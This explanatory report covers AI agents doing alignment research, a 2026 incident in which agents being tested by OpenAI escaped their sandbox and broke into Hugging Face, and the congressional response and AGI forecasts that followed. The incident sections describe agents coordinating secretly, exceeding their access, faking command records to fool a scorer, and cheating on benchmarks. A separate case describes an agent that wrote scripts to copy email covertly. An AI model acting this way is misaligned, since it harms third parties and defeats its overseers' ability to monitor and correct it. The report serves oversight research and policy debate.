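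The improvements generalised fairly well. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, their top method improved on the original model for all ten faults. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on almost every test with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because when agents optimised for only one, the gains did not generalise.

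For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which the study's team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour.

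But the people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents made about 150 attempts per fault and kept the best. The scoring also puts single attempts at a disadvantage, because failing to improve on one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the capability checks scored above zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. They see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

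They also compared 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were about the same. In April, vague human directions had helped a great deal by keeping the agents on different ideas, but by August the agents seemed to gain nothing from experts' specific suggestions.

After the runs, the researchers had a monitor search all 1,601 attempts for cheating. It found 39 cases (2.4%), which the researchers excluded. In most, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to hide from the reviewer that its plan was forbidden. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault. The true rate may be higher, because Opus 4.8 was confirming suspected cheating by copies of itself, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges tend to favour models like themselves.

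In the last experiment, a weaker model aligned a slightly stronger one, which is closer to superalignment. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training on around 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri tests used to measure the result, and the two models were only two points apart on a general index of capability (156 and 158).

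The researchers didn't test whether the repairs survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they say stronger human researchers with more time might have done better. They also note that agents can't optimise against a fault that has no benchmark, and a rare or new fault may lack one. Anthropic adds that accepted methods may have damaged important abilities that nobody measured. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later version's more cautious title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

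### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers could not be scored automatically. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives differs from its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

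They rejected both, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Engineering was not the reason, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault on their own. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents' opening ideas were also sensible and resembled the authors' own early approaches.

The agents misinterpreted their results. They abandoned good ideas after getting weak results on small or artificial datasets. On the personas question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals for detecting changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".

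A built-in AI reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw most of the same failures, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days.

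Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They plan to repeat the work with newer models, and the current results could soon be out of date. Still, the results contrast clearly with Anthropic's studies, where the August agents were also Opus 4.8. The model could improve a benchmark score for days on end but failed to identify when a research question needed a better experiment.

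### The argument over handing the work to AI

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, making a particular system more aligned, and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Anthropic's agents ran experiments in April and made particular systems more aligned in August. People had done the conceptual work before the agents started, by deciding that PGR and scores on the ten sets of benchmarks were worth improving.

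The case for delegation is that a large part of the work is scored, and AI agents can take that part over now. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can give a task even to an AI they don't trust if anyone can easily verify the result. Researchers would then have more time to work out which threats matter and to design new measures. Anthropic adds that running many cheap experiments may make up for the agents' poor sense of which ideas are promising.

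Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this leaves out the part most likely to go wrong. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, co-wrote the original debate proposal. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is safe to use. Somebody eventually has to turn a large body of research into a single estimate of that risk. Nobody can check the estimate by releasing a possibly dangerous system, so the research has to rely on indirect tests. Deciding what those tests show about the real risk is a matter of judgement, and people often get it wrong.

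Combining the evidence is difficult even if every study is individually sound. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Agents with the same training are more likely to share assumptions than a varied group of people, and they can produce far more papers than anyone can compare.

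Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI mistakes will be harder to find, even if the agents aren't working against their overseers. This is partly because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Some errors will also be ones that people don't expect. For instance, an agent testing a model for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test to the model. In other sciences, later results correct bad judgements, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

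None of this happened in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues. The agents reported their failures honestly, and their papers persuaded nobody. For now, an expert can easily see poor judgement in open-ended work. The danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe begins when agents write papers good enough to convince their reviewers. Better-looking work will therefore not by itself show that the problem has gone away.

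Anthropic suggests that if agents discover weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train agents to judge the vaguer questions as well. But developers would still have to assume that the training had worked on those questions. Bowkis and colleagues raise this objection to any method that trains on easy tasks and assumes the training will carry over to hard ones. They argue that debate doesn't yet solve the problem either, because it has no good way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another.

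The April and August results support part of the 2023 plan. AI can already do alignment research on problems where people have agreed on a good measure of success. Most of the questions that make superalignment hard have no such measure, so a person must still judge the work on them.

Anthropic worries that this will get harder. Its researchers could still understand the agents' methods in April, and spent much less time checking them than they would have needed to invent them. Over time, Anthropic warns, the ideas could become much harder to verify, or corrupted in ways that people struggle to catch. It calls the possible result an "alien science". Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow, and the short papers that agents had to write in August were a step in that direction. In September, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that the company did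 "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Singh reported in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*

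## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The agents were good at hacking but not superintelligent, and people could follow what the agents had done once they looked. Human oversight therefore failed at an easier task than overseeing superintelligent systems.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which the company had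 trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The internal model carried out most of the attack.

### What happened and when people noticed

The trouble began in training. On 12 May an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in a software service that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. OpenAI's report gives these dates:

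| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged messages and, by 26 May, reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests |
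| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed Hugging Face login details | OpenAI's report mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

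OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. It reported that the internal model's whole family was shut down by 23 July, but later found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined quickly, although they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

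The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

### Too many agents to watch

More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. Early on 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to release data that should have stayed private, and by that afternoon another was running code on the company's servers. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and a week after it ended.

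People could have noticed the problem sooner without superhuman intelligence. Two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but let the test continue. After the July failure, the managers responsible for incident response still did not understand what the messages meant. These errors resemble those of people in earlier studies who approved an agent's work without checking it, except that here a monitoring system had alerted OpenAI's staff.

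The amount of material was a more fundamental problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of a command, but missed other cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. People therefore already needed imperfect AI help to find out what these systems had done.

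### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's report describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were instead trying to get information from Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be done. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within four hours, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected such a check, so they tried to learn enough about the scorer to fool it.

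This account relies on reasoning that the agents wrote for themselves, which doesn't always match what drives a model's behaviour. In this case the reasoning is fairly good evidence, because the agents openly discussed cheating in it and seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it. Their attempts to fake records were aimed at the scorer, and the investigators found few signs that the agents meant to deceive people. But the same techniques altered transcripts that human investigators later had to read.

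### A rehearsal for takeover or a badly built test

In November 2026, Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto, speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's board. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defined a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, as people do now, with nobody able to effectively stop them. He said no quantitative model or comparable past event could supply a probability, but his own feeling was that developing AI as fast as possible would make the odds "something like a coin flip".

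The careers organisation 80,000 Hours published the lectures with a summary of the argument. According to the summary, developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to pursue high scores and cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. On this view, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt and ended with the agents in control of the computers that ran their tests, but the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

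Those are large omissions, and the second is most of what defines a takeover. The claim about training has better support. OpenAI reviewed the internal model's training runs and found that cheating had increased as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Agents also tried to probe systems outside the task more often and shared more information that they were not allowed to share.

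Cotra, one of the METR investigators, goes further than the report she worked on. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". It is hard to know what would count as halfway. More usefully, she observes that the agents were not trying hard to hide from people, and she thinks they easily could have done so if people had been scoring them. A later group might hide, and then there might be no obvious warning.

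The other reading is that OpenAI built a bad test and guarded it poorly. OpenAI's report calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents all at once. A tester could remove the broken tasks, limit how long agents work and separate them properly. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by security specialists at IANS, also stresses the gaps in monitoring and governance. The blogger abstatisticalconsulting, in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, thinks the attack required no more hacking ability than GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had already shown.

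OpenAI also has some evidence that ordinary safeguards work. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its coding product made agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack forbidden systems during ExploitGym. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI ran both experiments after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

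Better containment would probably have protected Hugging Face, but weak containment doesn't explain why so many agents tried to get out. Stricter containment would also limit what agents can do. A commenter on Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't just used machines with no outside connection, which is a fair question about a hacking test. But OpenAI gave agents access to shared software because many tasks require it, and customers will want agents that can use the internet. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

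### What would settle it

Both sides expect fixes to help at first, so a year without incidents would not settle the argument. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano accepts that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

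A better test would be to train a model after fixing the rewards that encouraged cheating, then give it an impossible task and a way to cheat that its training had not covered. If it and more capable successors reported that they couldn't do the task, that would suggest the July problem was fixable. If models stopped cheating only in the ways their developers had penalised, and hid other cheating better as they became more capable, Christiano would have the stronger case. Removing the impossible tasks would not be enough to test this, since people will sometimes give agents impossible jobs by mistake.

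METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, so the behaviour is not peculiar to OpenAI. Some of these incidents also involved poor containment, so they need to be sorted by cause. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models hacked three companies after a misunderstanding left a test connected to the internet.

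On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a case that is harder to blame on an insecure sandbox. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions had caused the behaviour, but wasn't sure.

The agreed scope of the outside investigation into the July attack excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had access only to records of what the internal model had done, not to the model itself. In late July, before the investigation began, METR had urged companies to study how training produces the motives behind serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers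 doing or reviewing the work.

### What Congress proposed

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful systems. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill covers a system if its training computation would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices and the company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it.

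The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after finding that a serious incident had occurred. Such an incident could involve an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, so the government might first require a company to disable one capability or reduce the system's computing power. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could inspect the results. Companies would also have to report incidents to the government, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

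The bill might not have covered the model that did most of the damage in July. OpenAI never intended to release this internal research model, so it had no outside users and earned no revenue of its own. Coverage would depend on how regulators distinguished one system from another.

Even with coverage, an order would probably not have come in time to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. In June, staff could have stopped the test but decided not to. The duty might have helped afterwards, when OpenAI took nine days to find and stop every version of the model. The company says it is building tools to halt tests faster.

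On 9 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which they had not formally introduced a week later. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would have a federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, work out how to find AI agents and keep them under control. Its guidelines would tell organisations how to track agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether that is an accepted use. The bill comes closer to addressing what went wrong in July, though guidelines would not have made OpenAI's staff act on the alerts they already had. Hugging Face might have benefited from knowing whose agents had attacked it, but agents using other people's login details would be hard to identify.

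A shutdown duty is useful while people can still recognise a dangerous system and turn it off. It does not address superalignment, because it does not make a system follow its operators' intentions. It also depends on people noticing that a system is hiding its actions or pursuing the wrong goal, which could be far harder than it was in July if the system is much smarter than its overseers.

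## What Congress has been told about how soon

Any duty to shut down a dangerous system has to become law before people need it. Since 2023, witnesses have warned congressional committees that there may not be much time. Their argument for acting early has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems much smarter than people may arrive by a certain date.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems do what people intend.
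3. Finding out will take years, and so will passing laws and putting them into effect.
4. Congress should therefore start making rules now.

The argument works only if preparation takes longer than the time left. Researchers and lawmakers can work at the same time, in which case preparation takes as long as the slower of the two. But some laws depend on research. Congress can't usefully require a safety test until somebody has invented one that works, so preparing a testing law takes the research time plus the time to pass the law.

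Most witnesses supplied only part of this argument, and their dates were for different events.

### The 2023 hearing

Twenty days after OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, a Senate subcommittee heard from three AI experts. Their testimony appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who helped develop modern deep learning, told Congress that leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He worried most that it could arrive in about five years, because society would need longer than that to prepare. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. Some risk would remain because some people would ignore the rules, so he also wanted research on defences.

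Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave no date. He said no one had solved the problem of how people can keep power over systems more powerful than they are. He also said nobody knew what goals large language models had, though they had probably absorbed some from imitating people. He put investment in AGI start-ups at about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the funding of the National Science Foundation, and did not expect any government agency to match it. Instead, he wanted companies to be required to withdraw systems that broke certain rules, which would give them a strong reason to find out how their systems worked.

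Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave Congress the nearest date for danger from AI, in this case from misuse. Extrapolating from the systems of the time, he saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply every missing step for a large-scale biological attack. He expected the dangers of truly autonomous models to come later, though perhaps not much later. He wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, whereas he thought moving chip production to the United States would take five to seven years.

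Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, merged these dates when he said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was perhaps just a couple of years away. None of them had said that in their opening statements, and two years was close to Amodei's figure for biological weapons. When Blumenthal asked for comments, Bengio said the timeline was very uncertain and might be a couple of decades, and Amodei repeated his separate estimates. The difference matters because a forecast about misuse doesn't show how long people have to solve superalignment.

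Senators supplied much of the evidence that lawmaking is slow. Josh Hawley said he had seen a lot of talk about regulating big technology companies but no movement towards a vote. Russell described negotiating for three years for access to a social media platform's data before the company backed out, and Amy Klobuchar replied that they didn't have three years to spare on AI. More than three years later, in December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas belonged in a final bill.

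### From AGI to automated research

In June 2024, an influential 165-page essay from outside Congress, *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. His main evidence was that models had steadily improved as they were trained on a larger scale, and he wrote that believing the claim required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". Four years earlier, GPT-2 could barely write a plausible sentence, but now there were few tests that models still failed.

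In *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Axios called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) objected that the essay's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. One difficulty is that rising test scores don't show which score corresponds to a researcher's whole job.

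That September, Saunders (2024) told senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that AGI could plausibly exist in "as little as three years", or by September 2027. He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He had been impressed by a new OpenAI model, o1, which could win a gold medal in an international programming contest for which he had trained for years. Its predecessor would have failed to qualify. He acknowledged that significant gaps remained. His claim would be hard to prove wrong because three years was the early end of a range and he gave no probability.

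Saunders had better evidence that the alignment problem was unsolved, because he had worked on it. He told the senators that no one knew how to keep AGI safe and under control, and that training on human approval would not be enough. He said the Superalignment team had been working out its methods as it went. He asked Congress for independent testing before and after release, an oversight body and protection for whistleblowers.

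At the same hearing, Toner (2024) focused in her written testimony on subjects that people inside the leading AI companies talked about differently from people outside. By the following June, members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party were discussing superintelligence. Beall (2025) told them that the United States was in two races with China, one for commercial dominance and one towards superintelligence. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi was working on a bill to require AGI to be aligned with human values. If nobody knows how to align AGI, that requirement would in practice ban it until someone finds out how.

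The clearest forecast came on 30 September 2026, at a Senate hearing held largely because of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. Vice President JD Vance had read its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence by automating AI research. He said AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and he put the chance that it would do "the whole research process, not just the coding" by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He expected this automation to come before superintelligence.

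Kokotajlo also argued that alignment was getting harder to check, for three reasons. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so tests will soon reveal little about how they behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming less informative. And they are getting so good at hacking that they might hide evidence of misbehaviour. Once AI does the research, he said, people will be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on AI-written explanations to understand what is going on.

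Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that other witnesses supported parts of this. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how far AI systems were from communicating in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. A year earlier, researchers had found an OpenAI model reasoning partly in something other than English. The only remedy he could suggest was training other models to translate, which he called very brittle.

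Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argued that Congress should act before working out a complete system of AI law. He said AI agents were already causing damage, so his argument didn't depend on a forecast. He also said that criminal laws that depend on a person's intent are poorly suited to AI agents. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain harms even if it was not at fault.

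Two senators doubted that slowing down would help. Gary Peters worried that the United States would fall behind if China didn't impose similar limits, and Joni Ernst was sure that China wouldn't pause. Gallego found it hard to believe that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. This disagreement affects what the rules should be more than when Congress should start work on them. Incident reporting, for example, would barely reduce the US lead, while a long pause could reduce it a great deal if other countries carried on.

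### Shorter deadlines in late 2026

Also in September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, was starting to happen across the industry. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Kokotajlo told senators that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with Amodei, but that none of them had meaningfully slowed down. He said that if they did, measures of progress towards automated research would start to rise more slowly.

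Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, was due to brief senators privately that month with Ajeya Cotra of METR and Max Tegmark, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. By November he was warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. That deadline depends on both how fast AI improves and how long a law takes. Someone who expected superintelligence in three years, and thought a law would take two years to have any effect, would also give Congress a year.

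On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that AI progress at the company, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explained that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which the company said could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was helping.

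Five days later the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo, one of the six forecasters, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. That matches his Senate testimony, which the new forecast superseded within six weeks.

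Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "Superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to a mathematician at Anthropic who had claimed the day before to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from Claude. This 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers is one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Wang argued that a system able to help with such a proof no longer lacked intelligence. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he saw the remaining gaps as specialist know-how, "plumbing and experimentation". He reasoned that AI should soon be able to automate AI research, because that work is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis.

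Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof the next day. Even if the proof holds, the inference is weak, because a proof can be hard to find but possible to check step by step, while AI research often depends on working out what an inconclusive experiment means. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed to interpret such experiments, so experimentation could be a large gap in AI systems' abilities.

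Wang didn't ask for a law. Common Dreams reported a complaint from Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, that Wang hadn't promised Meta would slow down either. In a follow-up that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduced, Wang said Meta's chief executive had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo had made a similar suggestion to the Senate. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used about half their computing power for AI research and development, and proposed reducing that share to, say, 10%.

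### Different events, and the step between them

| Who and when | What the date is for | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI | A few years to a couple of decades |
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI that could supply every missing step for a biological attack | Two to three years |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's or engineer's work | Plausibly by 2027 |
| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI, by OpenAI's definition | Plausibly in as little as three years |
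| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | AI that does the whole AI research process | About 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Hobbhahn, September 2026 | Fully automated AI researchers | Possibly within two years |
| Hinton, autumn 2026 | The last chance for Congress to act | Maybe a year |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Wang, November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Arriving", with no date |

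By autumn 2026, the most precise forecasts were of when AI research would be automated. Going from there to superintelligence would require recursive self-improvement, and its speed depends on whether AI improves faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Suppose the next generation of AI would take people 12 months to develop, but today's AI doubles their speed, so it takes six. If each new generation doubles the speed again and needs the same amount of research, the next two take three months and six weeks. But if each generation needs twice as much research as the one before, every generation takes six months and development never gets faster. A shortage of chips for experiments could have a similar effect.

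The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no clear bottleneck and no strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check the finding that the fastest forecasts most depend on.

### How the dates compare with measurements

Much of the forecasting relies on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to METR's January 2026 figures, time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model can do nearly every task in the set, the test can't show whether it could manage 20-hour jobs or 200-hour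 jobs.

Forecasters must therefore extend the trend past the point where anyone can measure it, and then decide how long a time horizon a given capability requires. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code, from late 2029 to mid-2028. His reasons included that the trend had sped up and that he now thought a time horizon of one working year would be enough, instead of three.

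A one-year requirement means a time horizon of about 2,000 working hours, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, reaching it would take about 28 months from spring 2026, or until summer 2028. A three-year requirement would add another 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The real model is more complicated than this calculation and uses the shorter horizon at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. But METR's data don't show whether one year or three is right. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accepted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder.

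They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, because an uplift of one means AI gives no help. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the next three doublings take them to 2, 3 and 5 times. Uplift is closer to the event they are forecasting, but they still have to choose the uplift at which people are no longer needed.

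METR's November estimate covers progress as a whole. The researchers would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and they guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If the causes multiply one another, AI's own contribution to a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. By the same method, AI's contribution would be 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range, a useful productivity gain, and 2.4 times at the high end, which would put AI far ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

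Anthropic has also published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, as judged by Anthropic's own models. People still led about three quarters of the work. If the AI-led part took no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI also speeds up the work people lead, so this doesn't contradict METR. But it shows why leading a quarter of the work is far from leading all of it, especially if people have kept the hardest parts.

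The AI Futures Project's own scenario predicted faster progress than has occurred, which is some reason for caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than during 2027. The forecast was still more accurate than many people would have expected from such a dramatic scenario.

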